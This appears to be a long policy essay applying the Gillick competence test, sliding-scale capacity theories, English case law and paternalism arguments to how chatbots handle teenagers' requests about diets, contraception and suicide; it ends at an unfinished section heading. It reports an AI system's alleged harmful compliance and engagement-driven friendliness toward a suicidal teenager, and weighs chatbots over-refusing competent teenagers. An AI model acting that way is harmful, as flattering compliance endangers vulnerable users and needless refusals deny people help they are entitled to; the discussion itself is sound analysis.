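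A defender of Gillick can fairly reply that the judges were answering a narrow question about lawful treatment, not offering a general theory of how to talk to teenagers. Lewis is strict about where the test applies, but still calls it flexible and child-centred and says it has modernised consent in clinics. A doctor who follows Lord Fraser's conditions also has to explain, listen and persuade before deciding anything, which involves the teenager a good deal.

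The reply protects Gillick as law, but it doesn't solve the problem for anyone who wants to use the test to set a chatbot's latitude. Suppose a system correctly judged the 14-year-old who wants to lose 10 kg in two weeks not competent to decide on a crash diet. It would have a reason not to write her a meal plan, but it would still have to determine what to say to her. A doctor would turn to her parents at that point.

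## Should the standard rise with the risk?

Understanding comes in degrees, and the judges in Gillick did not agree on how much of it a patient needs. Many bioethicists think it depends on what she stands to lose, a view known as the sliding scale of competence. A teenager with a hazy idea of how antibiotics work can probably agree to a course of them, but her doctor will want her to show much more understanding before accepting her refusal of a life-saving operation. A company that applied this scale to a chatbot would require more understanding from a teenager who asked about fasting than from one who asked about condoms.

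### Drane's three levels

Shipsides, Ruck Keene and Martin (2024), in *Risk and Capacity*, begin their history of the debate with an American presidential commission on medical ethics, which wrote in 1982 that doctors could require less capacity of the patient, and assess it less closely, when a decision had only minor consequences. In articles from 1984 and 1985, the bioethicist James Drane used the slogan "The greater the risk, the stricter the standard" and developed the idea into a standard with three levels.

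Culver and Gert (1990) describe Drane's levels in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence* and then argue against them. The medical examples here are illustrations and do not come from Drane.

| Level | Medical situation | What the patient must show | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The treatment is safe and clearly beneficial, with few alternatives | Awareness of the situation, and a yes | A 15-year-old agrees to antibiotics for a kidney infection |
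| Two | The diagnosis is doubtful, the treatment is somewhat dangerous or may fail, or there are real alternatives | Understanding of the risks and outcomes of each option, and a decision based on it | A 16-year-old with a torn knee ligament chooses between surgery and physiotherapy |
| Three | The patient's decision looks irrational and threatens life | Reasons that connect the medical facts to personal values, and that are not purely private | A 17-year-old refuses an operation for appendicitis |

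Drane defines the top level by the patient's decision and the others by the treatment. A girl who agrees to an appendix operation therefore needs only a rough idea of what is going on, but if she refuses, she has to give her reasons.

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who had worked on the commission's report, defended a version without fixed levels in a 1986 article and in their book *Deciding for Others* (1989). In their version, the competence required depends on how the likely result of the patient's choice compares with those of the alternatives. They require only minimal competence if the choice looks much better than the alternatives, and maximal competence if it looks much worse.

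The argument for the scale runs roughly like this:

1. Doctors assess competence for two purposes: to let people run their own lives, and to protect them from harm.
2. The abilities involved come in degrees, so somebody has to decide how much is enough.
3. A low bar leaves some people to make decisions they do not understand, and a high bar takes decisions away from people who could have made them.
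4. The harm from a badly understood choice ranges from almost nothing to death.
5. So the bar should be low when a choice can do little harm, and should rise as the possible harm grows.

Culver and Gert reject the starting point because they think the only purpose of assessing competence is to protect self-determination. Also, the conclusion that the standard should rise with the risk follows only if wrongly overruling somebody does about the same harm whatever is at stake. Pugh (2024), in *Capacity, Autonomy, and Risk*, argues that this harm grows with the risk, since the riskiest decisions may also matter most to whether a person's life follows her own values.

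### Competent to say yes but not no

Pugh imagines Joe, who needs a safe operation to remove an early cancer. On the sliding scale, Joe might be competent to agree to the operation but not to refuse it, even though his mental abilities are the same in both cases. Buchanan and Brock saw this consequence and accepted it. Writing in 1991, the critic Mark Wicclair found it odd, because a patient has to weigh having the treatment against going without it, whichever she chooses.

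Culver and Gert describe a patient, himself a doctor, who is temporarily depressed, wishes to die, and refuses treatment for a condition that is somewhat disabling but not dangerous. He understands everything, so Drane would count him as competent. If the condition became life-threatening and he kept refusing with the same understanding and motives, Drane would have to call him incompetent unless he could give reasons that made sense to other people. In another of their examples, two doctors agree on everything they have observed about a patient, but because they disagree about how dangerous his illness is, one would find him competent to refuse more tests and the other would not.

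Something similar happens in real hospitals. *Difficult Capacity Cases*, an interview study with psychiatrists in three jurisdictions, includes the case of a woman with anorexia who also had trouble swallowing. An assessor decided that she lacked the capacity to choose what to eat. A speech and language therapist then explained that certain foods were less likely to choke her than staff had thought, and a psychiatrist found that she had capacity. Different people made the two assessments, so the lower estimate of risk may not fully explain the change.

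Ian Wilks defended the scale in 1999 by comparing the patient to an acrobat. A moderately skilled acrobat might be competent to walk a wire with a net but not without one, although her balance is the same either way. Pugh replies that the comparison fails because skill at wire-walking includes avoiding serious injury, while the ability to make your own decisions does not include the ability to make safe ones. If it did, no well-informed adult could competently take up smoking.

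A more careful version of the scale survives Wicclair's objection. Den Hartogh (2015), in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, agrees that nobody can be competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it, since the patient needs the authority to choose between the two. But he sees no inconsistency in requiring more competence for a choice that includes a dangerous option. A patient who falls short would then be unable to make that choice at all, and somebody else would have to consent even if she agreed to the treatment. This version is stricter than Drane's. A frightened 13-year-old who agreed to have her appendix out would need a parent's signature, because she was not competent to refuse.

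In *Complexity, not Severity*, Mellgard and Gligorov propose that the standard should rise only with how hard the decision is to understand. Severity and complexity often differ. Choosing between two acne treatments can be complicated even when little is at stake, whereas it is easy to understand that you will bleed to death without a transfusion. Their proposal fits the decision-specific test in Gillick, and it avoids the asymmetry between accepting and refusing, because both involve the same facts. But it would do little to protect the 14-year-old dieter, because the dangers of starving yourself are not very complicated and she may be able to recite them. Protecting her would require a reason other than the difficulty of the decision.

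### Outcomes disguised as ability

Culver and Gert also accuse the scale's defenders of disguising a judgement about the patient's choice as a judgement about his competence. They describe a severely depressed man who has stopped eating and drinking because he wants to die. Several drugs have failed, and he refuses electroconvulsive therapy and a drip. He knows that his doctors think his illness is probably reversible and that he will die without food and water. Suppose his mood lifts slightly and he agrees to treatment. Nobody would question his competence. Then his mood drops and he refuses again. He knows the same things both times, so if the doctors are entitled to overrule him, it must be because of what he chose.

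They think the doctors *are* entitled to overrule him and should be honest about why. In their view, a doctor may override even a competent patient if the refusal will bring death or serious permanent injury and the patient has no adequate reason for it. They count a reason as adequate if any significant group of competent people regards it as adequate, which would presumably protect most religious refusals.

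Buchanan and Brock replied that this would overturn a basic principle of medical law, that a competent patient's informed choice stands. They expected an intolerable amount of abuse, because doctors would call patients irrational merely for having unusual values. Culver and Gert answered that doctors can already do this by calling a patient incompetent, and that an open rule with a strict definition would protect patients better.

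Den Hartogh thinks the two sides would mostly overrule the same people. Under the sliding scale, the ban on overruling competent patients becomes true by definition, because the danger is already used to decide who is competent. He would rather openly weigh the patient's abilities, the risk, how important the choice is to her own values, and how intrusive it would be to overrule her. He also challenges anyone who wants a fixed standard to say where it comes from and why, if harm is irrelevant, it should require more than the bare ability to choose.

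Even when risks are weighed openly, someone has to decide what counts as harm. The legal scholar Elyn Saks raised this objection to a standard that rises with risk in 1991. A surgeon may regard a blood transfusion as harmless, while a Jehovah's Witness may regard it as a grave wrong. If the surgeon's view sets the standard, it is already partly weighted against the patient before anyone assesses her.

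### Better evidence in place of greater ability

Lord Donaldson said in a 1992 case about an adult that "the more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required". Shipsides and colleagues point out that the ability a patient must have, the strength of the evidence for it, or the effort put into assessing it could each rise with the risk. They argue that the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which governs most health decisions in England and Wales from the age of 16, is best read as allowing only the effort to rise, along with the amount of information required when a decision is more complicated. The Act also forbids treating people as unable to decide "merely" because their decision is unwise. An assessor can therefore treat a risky or unwise decision as a reason to assess capacity more carefully, but not as proof of incapacity.

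Pugh defends something close to this. He starts from a distinction that the philosopher Thomas Douglas drew in 2022, between having the ability to decide for oneself and passing a test for it. Any test will pass some people who lack the ability and fail some who have it. Douglas suggested a higher pass mark for refusals, because doctors mostly offer treatments that do people good. If a doctor wrongly passes a patient, the patient still gets a useful treatment if they accept it, but goes without it if they refuse.

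Pugh objects that a higher pass mark would stop more incompetent people from refusing treatment, but also more competent people. Forcing an operation on someone who has competently refused it is a serious wrong. He would keep the pass mark the same and ask for better evidence as the stakes rise. If an elderly man with a broken leg suddenly refused to go back to his care home, his doctors could ask a specialist whether he was depressed and ask his daughter what he used to say about living there. Either answer might show that the doctors were wrong at first, whether they had thought him competent or incompetent. Pugh doesn't want this for every decision, because assessments take time and money, and close questioning can upset people and damage their trust in themselves.

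Wilks argued that checking less carefully amounts to lowering the standard, just as a teacher who sets an easier exam lowers the standard for passing. Pugh replied that an easier exam is only worse at detecting who has learned the material, and that a student who barely passes it has not learned the material any better.

### Re R and Re W

English law treats a minor's consent differently from a minor's refusal, and two Court of Appeal cases established this soon after Gillick. In *Re R* (1991), a 15-year-old with intermittent psychosis had accepted sedatives but refused antipsychotic drugs. One Pump Court's *Re R (A Minor) (Wardship; Consent to Treatment)*, an account by her father's barrister, describes her as Gillick competent. Lord Donaldson thought she was not, but that the court could override her either way. He also said that consent from either a competent child or a parent was enough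 to make treatment lawful, so a doctor with a parent's consent could treat a child who refused.

*Re W* (1992) extended this to a 16-year-old, who could consent to treatment under the Family Law Reform Act. She had anorexia and did not want to move to a specialist hospital. According to The Independent's *Law Report* (1992), where she appears as J, the court overrode her because irreversible harm to her health was imminent, and held that minors over 16 have no absolute right to refuse treatment. The statute made her consent valid but did not remove anyone else's power to consent for her. The judgment in *Re W (a minor)* still requires a court to start with "a strong predilection" to give effect to the wishes of a 16- or 17-year-old who is not mentally incompetent.

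Courts have kept to this since. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *When is a refusal by a 16 or 17 year old* reports that Sir James Munby upheld both decisions in 2021 against a wide-ranging challenge on behalf of a Jehovah's Witness. Later that year the Court of Appeal dealt with two more Jehovah's Witnesses, E and F. They were 16 years 8 months and 17 years 5 months old (Granet, 2021, *Jehovah's Witnesses and blood transfusions for 16- and 17-year-olds*). E had appendicitis and agreed to surgery but not to blood. *The Inherent Jurisdiction and Serious Medical Treatment* (Patel, Gardner and Kelly, 2022) puts the risk of a haemorrhage that would require blood products at about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Judges had declared that doctors could lawfully give blood to either patient if necessary to prevent serious injury or death. Neither needed it, as 39 Essex Chambers' *E & F (Minors)* (2021)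 explains, and the Court of Appeal dismissed their appeals.

The sliding scale cannot explain the result for E and F, because the courts accepted that both were competent to decide about blood transfusions. The judges did roughly what Culver and Gert recommend, which is to acknowledge that a patient is competent and overrule her anyway. But they gave E's religious objection to blood less weight than Culver and Gert would, even though many competent adults share it.

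Parents' continuing power to consent is also a weak justification. It allows a doctor to treat with a parent's permission, but it does not explain why that permission should outweigh a competent daughter's refusal, or why a court can authorise treatment that her parents also oppose.

Some lawyers argue that refusing all treatment takes more thought than accepting it. This may be true of how patients behave, since people often agree to operations without much thought. But a girl who agrees to life-saving surgery without realising that she would otherwise die has not really understood what she is agreeing to. The philosopher John Harris called the legal distinction between accepting and refusing treatment "palpable nonsense" for a similar reason.

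Douglas's point about recommended treatments is more convincing. Doctors usually propose treatments that help, so mistakenly accepting one usually does less harm than mistakenly refusing it. The exception is a treatment whose benefits are disputed, such as puberty blockers. In the Bell case, the worry was about patients who consented to them. This suggests that the law should consider what the patient could lose from her decision, whether she accepts or refuses treatment.

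Judges have also said that they want children to survive to adulthood, when they can make such decisions for themselves. That is a serious reason when the risk is death or irreparable damage, but it doesn't cover a refusal that a patient could safely reconsider next month. It is also a reason to overrule a minor even if she is competent, so it doesn't show that she is incompetent.

In *Re W*, Lord Donaldson doubted that the girl was competent, because anorexia can create a wish not to be cured. Den Hartogh notes that patients with anorexia are often good at reasoning from their values to a decision, but give extraordinary priority to being thin. If this priority conflicts with values the patient has held for longer, he would treat it as a reason to doubt that the choice is really hers. Asking the 14-year-old dieter only to explain the risks would not reveal this problem.

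### A threshold for answering

Douglas's argument about the costs of mistakes can be turned into a simple rule for a chatbot. Let *p* be the probability that the user is competent to make this particular decision. Let *B* be the benefit of a full answer to a user who is competent, and *H* the harm of the same answer to one who is not. If a refusal counts as zero, a full answer is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H* on average. That is positive, and the system should answer in full, when

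*p* > *H*/(*B* + *H*).

If the harm is four times the benefit, the system should answer only if the user is more than 80 per cent likely to be competent. If the harm is a quarter of the benefit, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. These ratios are made up to illustrate the arithmetic. A request for a crash diet might resemble the first case and a question about contraception the second, but someone would have to estimate the real harms and benefits.

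The rule gives a unit of harm the same weight as a unit of benefit. A company that puts teenagers' safety first, as OpenAI does, might count harm double, which would raise the 80 per cent threshold to 89 per cent. The rule also assumes that teenagers do not adjust their stories to get an answer, and that a full answer only helps competent users and only harms the rest. The last assumption may well be false for emergency contraception, because a girl who understands it poorly can still benefit from knowing where to get it. If she does, *H* is zero or negative and the system should answer whatever the value of *p*. This is much like Drane's lowest level, where a patient needs hardly any understanding to consent to a safe and useful treatment.

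If the information is easy to find elsewhere, the threshold may fall, rise or stay the same, depending on which users would find it after a refusal. If half the competent users and half the others would get the same answer from a search engine, *B* and *H* both halve and the threshold doesn't change. Suppose instead that the harm is four times the benefit, which puts the threshold at 80 per cent. If three-quarters of the users who are not competent would find the information anyway, while the competent ones would give up, the harm that a refusal can prevent shrinks to the size of the benefit, and the threshold drops to 50 per cent. If half the competent users would find it and the others would not, the threshold rises to 89 per cent. A refusal might also send a teenager to a forum with worse advice than the chatbot would have given. In that case, answering could reduce harm even among users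 who are not competent, and there would be no threshold.

A safe completion is a third option between refusal and a full answer. Suppose it provides half the benefit of a full answer and a tenth of the harm. The same arithmetic then gives two thresholds, one for providing a safe completion and a higher one for providing a full answer.

| Harm compared with benefit | Only refusal or a full answer | With a safe completion available |
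|---|---|---|
| Four times as large | Full answer above 80% | Safe completion from 44%, full answer above 88% |
| A quarter as large | Full answer above 20% | Safe completion from 5%, full answer above 31% |

When a system can do some good at little risk by giving a partial answer, it refuses outright less often, but a full answer becomes harder to justify.

Under this rule, the stakes affect the decision about what to say but not the definition of competence, so a teenager would not count as less competent because her question was dangerous. Culver and Gert's two doctors could agree on *p* and argue about *H*, which is what they should be arguing about. But somebody still has to define competence, which is den Hartogh's challenge, and Saks's question about who defines harm now applies to whoever sets *B* and *H*.

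The rule also differs from the usual slogan about risk, because the threshold does not move if the benefit and the harm both double. The calculation can therefore include Pugh's worry about competent people who lose out, provided that *B* includes the value of deciding for oneself. However, doubling both the benefit and the harm doubles the value of finding out more about the user. If the harm is four times the benefit and the user is 50 per cent likely to be competent, the system should refuse, and gains nothing. A perfect check would let it answer the competent half, for an average gain of half of *B*. Higher stakes therefore make it worth asking more questions, as Pugh recommends, although real checks make mistakes and so gain less.

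Without a check, a threshold of 80 per cent excludes many competent teenagers who fall just below it. If the system correctly estimates that each teenager in a group has a 70 per cent chance of being competent to make the decision, and refuses them all, seven out of ten of those refused are competent.

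## Is asking a chatbot like consenting to treatment?

A surgeon needs consent because he acts on the patient's body. In its 2025 ruling on the boy in Ghana, the Court of Appeal explained that Gillick exists to give doctors clarity when they need valid consent for a procedure. A company whose chatbot answers a teenager's question about an operation does not act on the teenager's body, so it does not need consent or face the problem Gillick addresses.

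The test might still be a useful analogy. *Gillick is not a universal test*, a commentary on the ruling from Mental Capacity Law and Policy, treats some non-medical decisions, such as a child's agreement to being confined, as close to treatment, and others, such as a change of name, as much less close. The commentator hopes judges will now ask whether a label for a child's maturity answers the question before them. For chatbots, the answer depends a great deal on what the teenager is asking for.

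### Medical rules for advice alone

Lord Fraser's five conditions cover contraceptive advice as well as treatment, so they apply even when a UK doctor only talks to a 15-year-old about contraception. The GMC, which regulates UK doctors, applies the conditions to both in its guidance *0–18 years*.

These conditions apply to a doctor advising a patient. Nobody assesses a girl before she reads a leaflet about emergency contraception or hears about it in a school lesson. A chatbot's answer is much like a leaflet if she asks how long after sex the pill works, but more like a consultation if she gives her dates and her other medicines and asks what to do.

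Under the guidance, a doctor who gives no advice because the patient does not understand it must normally still keep the consultation confidential, with exceptions such as a risk of death or serious harm. A doctor who objects to giving the advice on moral grounds must say so and make sure a colleague takes over as quickly as possible, because young people may find it hard to arrange this themselves. This is much more than a chatbot does when it apologises and offers a helpline number.

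Other European countries disagree about advice. *Seeking medical advice without parental involvement*, a comparison by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) from when the UK was still a member, lists eight countries where parents must be informed if a child seeks medical advice or treatment. In eleven others this depends on the child's maturity, and several use a fixed age, usually 16. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which FRA quotes, wants children to have confidential medical advice without parental consent "irrespective of the child's age", at least where their safety or well-being requires it. The committee considers competence relevant to consent, but does not make it a condition of getting advice.

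### Five kinds of request

A request for facts usually isn't tied to a particular decision. A girl who asks how emergency contraception works may need it tonight, but she may also be revising for a biology test or asking for a friend. Requiring competence first would also be circular, because patients become competent partly by learning the facts, and a doctor finds out whether a patient understands advice by giving it. *AI-assisted consent in paediatric medicine* puts information first, proposing that language models supply tailored information to help young people develop and demonstrate competence, which clinicians would still judge. A company may have good reason to withhold a few facts, such as lethal doses, but a test of understanding would not identify who should have them, because a teenager who means to harm himself could pass it.

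Personal advice fits the test better, because it makes sense to ask whether the 15-year-old can weigh up the consequences of taking the pill, or the 14-year-old those of starting the diet. But they decide after the conversation. Consent lets a doctor go ahead, whereas a girl who gets advice can ignore it or ask somebody else. Many teenagers seem to want this arrangement. In *From Efficiency to Meaning* (2026), a study of how adolescents imagine using AI for their health, participants expected to lead the investigation of their own symptoms while the AI guided them and referred them on. One said the AI should recommend contacting a physician.

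The 15-year-old still has to get the pill from a pharmacist or a doctor, who can ask her questions. But the 14-year-old can start eating less at dinner without seeing a professional first, so a mistake in the advice about dieting is harder for anyone else to catch.

With creative writing, the only definite decision is to write the story, and nobody has to prove competence for that. Schools give teenagers *Romeo and Juliet* without checking whether they can weigh up the risks. For the 17-year-old's story, it matters whether the text contains a method that would work in real life and whether the story is really about its author, and competence settles neither question. A system could judge the first from the draft, but the second requires some idea of how the writer is feeling.

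Companionship and roleplay have no single moment of decision. A teenager could agree to the risks when she signs up, but she cannot know then how attached she will be in six months. Internet Matters' *Me, myself and AI* (2025) includes a survey of 1,000 UK children aged 9 to 17. Of those who used chatbots, 35 per cent said it felt like talking to a friend, and 12 per cent said they used them because they had no one else to speak to. Among users with special educational needs or a health condition requiring professional help, 23 per cent gave that reason.

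*Chatbots, Teens, and the Lure of AI Sirens* (Frattone and Ruggeri, 2025) describes how Adam Raine's use of ChatGPT changed over about seven months, from homework help to confiding his plans for suicide. According to the paper's account of his parents' lawsuit, OpenAI's logs recorded 213 mentions of suicide. It would be hard to pick the message at which someone should have assessed his competence, but a system that monitored the conversations for signs of danger throughout would have had many chances to intervene.

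A teenager who asks an AI agent to take an action, such as making a purchase, makes the clearest decision on this list and the one closest to consent, because she authorises it to act for her at a known price and time. But contract law already has its own rules for minors. Lewis notes that in Scotland a person of 16 has full legal capacity to enter into transactions, while in England a minor can escape many contracts. Shops also have their own age checks. If the 14-year-old asked an agent to order diet pills through her mother's account, the seller might think it was dealing with an adult. The agent would have to check her authority to buy the pills as well as her understanding of them.

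### What the clinic provides

A doctor owes a patient a duty of care. When Frattone and Ruggeri wrote in October 2025, the law had not settled whether an AI company owes anything similar. The Raines claim that OpenAI breached such a duty and that ChatGPT was a defective product, but American courts have often been reluctant to treat software as a product. In 2019 a federal court in New Jersey declined to treat a model that estimated defendants' risk before trial as a product, because it supplied information and recommendations. After a newspaper reader was harmed by following inaccurate health advice, the EU's Court of Justice held that product liability covered the printed paper but not the information in it. EU law now counts software as a product, but it is still unclear whether that includes what a chatbot tells people. California's new right to sue will apply only if an operator has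 broken Adam's Law.

A doctor can also examine the patient. He could weigh the 14-year-old and find that she is already underweight, whereas a chatbot usually has to rely on the weight she types. He can also ask her to come back next week. A companion chatbot with a memory could raise the subject again, but under Adam's Law memory will be off by default for under-16s. The rule protects younger teenagers' privacy and may limit their attachment, but it also prevents this kind of follow-up by default.

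The assessment is also a chance to detect abuse, since a request for contraception may come from a girl whom an older man is exploiting. The GMC tells doctors to consider a young person's behaviour, living circumstances and vulnerabilities, and to look for large differences in age or power between sexual partners. Doctors may not be able to identify exploitation without knowing who the partner is, but they must weigh the need to know against the trust they could lose by asking. A girl could understand emergency contraception perfectly and still need protection, and a chatbot that tested only her understanding would miss this.

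Finally, as Douglas noted, doctors mostly offer treatments that do people good. A patient can accept or refuse what her doctor offers, but she cannot choose any operation she likes. Her consent is therefore a second check, after the doctor's own judgment. A teenager brings her own idea to a chatbot, and nobody has checked it beforehand, so if the chatbot wrongly judges her competent to choose a crash diet, it will give her one.

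Lewis gives a similar reason for not applying Gillick to research. Treatment is meant to benefit the patient, while a study is meant to produce knowledge and may not benefit the participant. A chatbot's answer falls somewhere between the two because it is meant to help the user and serve a business.

### What the chatbot adds

A doctor who misjudges one patient in fifty and sees 200 teenagers a year makes four mistakes a year, while a chatbot with the same error rate makes 20,000 in a million conversations. The chatbot's mistakes will also tend to be alike, because the same model answers everyone, so a teenager it wrongly turns away may be turned away again if she starts a new chat. But a company that finds a pattern in its chatbot's mistakes can correct it for everybody, which no health service can do with its doctors.

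A chatbot's constant availability helps the 15-year-old most, since she may be asking at eleven on a Saturday night. But it also lets a lonely teenager talk for hours and anyone rephrase a refused request until it works, whereas few doctors see the same patient repeatedly in one evening.

The company may also profit when a teenager keeps talking. The Raines allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT friendly and compliant to increase engagement, at the expense of safety. Frattone and Ruggeri agree with much of this, and regard a line such as "I'm here if you want to talk more" as a manipulative nudge when the user is suicidal. A human counsellor might say the same words out of kindness, but they are suspect from a chatbot because its maker may gain from a longer conversation, whether or not it helps the user. Private doctors have commercial interests too, but a regulator can stop them from practising.

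### Whose values?

A recent argument in medical ethics is that online platforms weaken two assumptions behind Gillick, that a child who shows understanding in the consulting room can decide and that the preferences she expresses are her own. Suppose that for months an app has shown a girl videos of thin people fasting, because she watches them to the end. She may come to think that fasting is safer than it is, and to want to be thin more than she otherwise would. A doctor who corrected her about the risks would still not address her desire to be thin, because Gillick includes no question about how she came to have it.

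The argument is fairly cautious. It applies only to decisions closely tied to what a child has seen online, and heavy app use does not count as proof that she is incompetent. The suggested remedy is for clinicians to ask about the child's online activity, using questions that still need testing.

There is some support for the general picture. *Digital child protection in social networks* describes how digital platforms now pass on values and norms that used to come from family, school and community. Mbioh argues that YouTube's and TikTok's recommendation systems make it hard to separate what users choose from what the platforms steer them towards, and that British and EU law wrongly treats agency as something a person simply has.

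The argument applies to some uses of chatbots more than others. A feed chooses what a teenager sees next, but she usually starts a conversation with a chatbot and picks the subject. A chatbot has little chance to change what she values when it answers one question about the morning-after pill. It has much more over months of companionship, particularly because, as Internet Matters points out, a chatbot designed to be friendly may agree with things that are untrue or unsafe. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, also warns that effects that seem small in one exchange can build up over time and across populations. If the same chatbot then assessed the teenager's competence, it might be approving preferences it had helped to create.

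The best reply is that everyone's values are shaped by outside influences. A.C. and the two older Jehovah's Witnesses presumably got their views on blood from their families and congregations, and the judges did not find them incompetent for that reason. Adults use the same apps, and nobody suggests testing them before they go on a diet. If outside influence alone made a choice inauthentic, no choice would be authentic. Mbioh's own view of agency strengthens this reply, because if agency always arises between people and their surroundings, there is no uninfluenced teenager to compare with the influenced one.

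This reply defeats the broad version of the argument but not a narrower one about hidden influence. A congregation tells its members what it believes and why, but a girl using a recommendation system isn't told that a video was chosen to keep her watching, and she might want something different if she knew. Hidden influence is a good reason to ask the 14-year-old where she got the figure of 10 kg, but a poor reason for a company to judge her incompetent, especially if its own product influenced her. It would be fairer to change the product, much as Reinecke and colleagues recommend when they ask for limits on engagement-maximising design.

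### Librarians, helplines and school nurses

Librarians have long answered sensitive questions from strangers. The American Library Association's *Access to Library Resources and Services for Minors*, last amended in 2025, opposes limits based on age or "apparent maturity". Under the policy, librarians should not act in place of parents, who may restrict only their own children's reading. A librarian who followed this policy would reject both OpenAI's age line and a Gillick test.

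Bunge, in *Ethics and the Reference Librarian*, explains that librarians serve anonymous people whose needs and abilities they cannot really know, so they help people find and use information but do not interpret it for them or recommend a course of action. They should not give medical or legal advice, because they are not trained for it. He also suggests that when time is short, a confused reader may deserve more help than a confident one, whereas in a Gillick test confusion counts against the patient.

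Some writers on library ethics have thought that librarians should withhold information about suicide from people it might harm. Bunge disagrees, and quotes Dorothy Broderick, who believed that most people with access to all points of view will choose what is least destructive, and who worried more about decisions made in ignorance. She may be right about most people, but a rule about suicide methods exists to protect the few who might choose otherwise. Unlike a librarian, who hands over a book that somebody else wrote and edited, a chatbot writes the answer itself, fits it to the person asking and takes follow-up questions. It therefore constantly crosses Bunge's line between finding information and giving advice, so his model works well for plain facts but badly for advice such as a personal diet plan.

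Helplines are a better guide to conversations with teenagers in distress. Childline, the UK helpline for children, promises confidentiality and lists exceptions, including a belief that someone's life is in danger and abuse by a person in a position of trust who could hurt other children. It tells young people that it can usually keep even suicidal thoughts private. Altman's plan for ChatGPT sets a lower bar for disclosure, since the plan is to try to reach the parents of a user under 18 who has suicidal thoughts. Childline's exceptions depend on danger, not on the caller's competence, but it has trained counsellors to judge the danger.

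School nurses who give advice by text are the closest comparison to a chatbot giving personal advice. *Secure text messaging with school nursing teams*, from The King's Fund, describes ChatHealth, a messaging service that nurses in Leicestershire helped to create. In a 2014–15 pilot covering 65,000 children and young people, the nurses received about 100 extra requests for support a month. Many came from first-time users. More adolescent boys also asked for support, though they had been less likely than girls to see a nurse in person. The figures don't show whether anyone's health improved, but they suggest that some teenagers will ask by text what they would not ask face to face.

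The nurses work without several things a clinic has. In Somerset, a teenager need not give a name, according to Somerset Council, so a nurse may know no more about her than a chatbot would. But qualified nurses write the replies, they have a duty of care if a safeguarding problem arises, and the system keeps a record and shows which messages are unanswered. The service is also slow. Kent Community Health NHS Foundation Trust aims to reply within 24 hours, Monday to Friday, according to its *ChatHealth* page, which directs anyone who needs help sooner to other services. The 15-year-old who writes on a Saturday night may have to wait until at least Monday for a reply.

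A nurse who is texting with the girl can also book her an appointment, where someone can examine her, assess her competence and give her the treatment. A chatbot can direct her to a pharmacy, but unless its maker has an arrangement with a health service, nobody will notice if she doesn't go.

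## Paternalism and the autonomy of adolescents

Even if a chatbot could tell exactly how well each user understood a decision, its maker would still have to choose whether a 16-year-old who understands as much as an adult should get the same answer. OpenAI's rules imply that on some subjects she should not, and the company cites her safety as the reason. Philosophers call such a reason paternalistic because it appeals to the good of the person who loses a choice.

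### Soft and hard paternalism

Godwin (2020), in *Children's Capacities and Paternalism*, defines paternalism narrowly, as well-meant force or coercion. A chatbot's refusal would hardly count, since it doesn't force the teenager to do anything. But a company that gives an answer to adults and withholds it from teenagers for their own good acts for the same kind of reason, so the same arguments are relevant.

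The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished soft paternalism from hard paternalism. In John Stuart Mill's example, a man is about to step onto a bridge that, unknown to him, is close to collapse. A soft paternalist would grab him, because the man does not want to fall into the river and so has not really chosen to. If he still wants to cross after hearing about the danger, a soft paternalist must let him, but a hard paternalist would hold him back.

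As Franklin-Hall explains in *On Becoming an Adult* (2013), Feinberg accepted two grounds for treating a harmful choice as not truly voluntary. Either the person did not understand what he was doing, or "he couldn't help it". The second ground covers threats from other people and powerful compulsions such as addiction or mental illness, but not everyday weakness of will.

Most limits on children can be defended as soft paternalism. Young children misjudge dangers and find it hard to control themselves, so many of their harmful choices are not voluntary in Feinberg's sense. Warning the man about the bridge takes a few seconds, but explanation cannot make up for a child's inexperience, which is why adults interfere with children so often and for so many years. Liberals like this defence because it is compatible with letting adults make their own mistakes.

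Soft paternalism gets harder to apply as the child grows up. A 14-year-old who wants to lose 10 kg in two weeks may not know that this is dangerous, and a soft paternalist would tell her. If she still wanted the diet, he could withhold it only on the ground that something like an eating disorder was driving her. That may well be true, but it is a claim about her, not about 14-year-olds in general. A 15-year-old who asks about emergency contraception has noticed a risk and wants to reduce it, which is hard to call involuntary.

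### The equal-competence argument

If limits on children depend on what they cannot yet do or understand, the limits should end when the inability does. Set out in steps, the argument goes:

1. Age affects how far others may restrict a person only because it is a rough sign of competence.
2. Some 16-year-olds are as competent to make certain decisions as adults who are free to make them.
3. People who are equally competent to make a decision should be equally free to make it.
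4. So nobody may restrict one of these 16-year-olds for her own good where the same restriction on the adult would be wrong.

The first premise is widely accepted. Franklin-Hall quotes the philosopher David Archard, who thinks denying children rights merely because they are younger would be as arbitrary as denying rights to people who are short or have less hair.

Godwin tests how seriously people take this premise with an example in which two adults, Abby and Betsy, and two children, Cathy and Dorothy, follow the same unhealthy diet. Betsy and Dorothy would change what they eat after reading an educational webpage, but only mild coercion would work on Abby and Cathy. If competence is what matters, it is wrong to coerce Dorothy, who does not need it, and anyone allowed to coerce Cathy is also allowed to coerce Abby. Godwin expects many people to resist these conclusions, even though they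 usually defend limits on children by pointing to what children cannot do.

The example also shows that equal treatment need not mean more freedom for teenagers. A company could achieve it by restricting adults like Abby too, an option that Adam's Law leaves open.

The second premise is almost certainly true, because a few mature 16-year-olds and a few careless adults are enough to make it so. Evidence is needed to establish how many teenagers it covers, and the number also depends on what competence includes. Godwin separates the ability to reach a sensible decision from the ability to carry it out. One of her imaginary townspeople agrees that sugar will bring on diabetes but cannot stop eating it. Similarly, a 16-year-old might explain the risks of fasting as well as any adult but be less able to stop once she had started.

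Less obviously, the third premise assumes that two equally competent people do not differ in any other relevant way, but they might stand to lose different amounts. A limit that ends in eighteen months burdens a person less than one that lasts for life, and several replies to the argument build on this difference.

A few writers think the whole argument allows too much paternalism. In *Childhood and Personhood*, Tamar Schapiro discusses Howard Cohen, who argued in 1980 for equal rights for children. Cohen agreed that children make worse decisions than adults, but did not see why this entitled anyone to decide for them. An adult who knows nothing about law can hire a lawyer and still ignore the advice, and Cohen thought children should have advisers on the same terms. A chatbot that only explained why a crash diet was a bad idea would be close to what he had in mind, but a chatbot can also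 write the meal plan, which goes beyond the adviser's role he described.

### Keeping the future open

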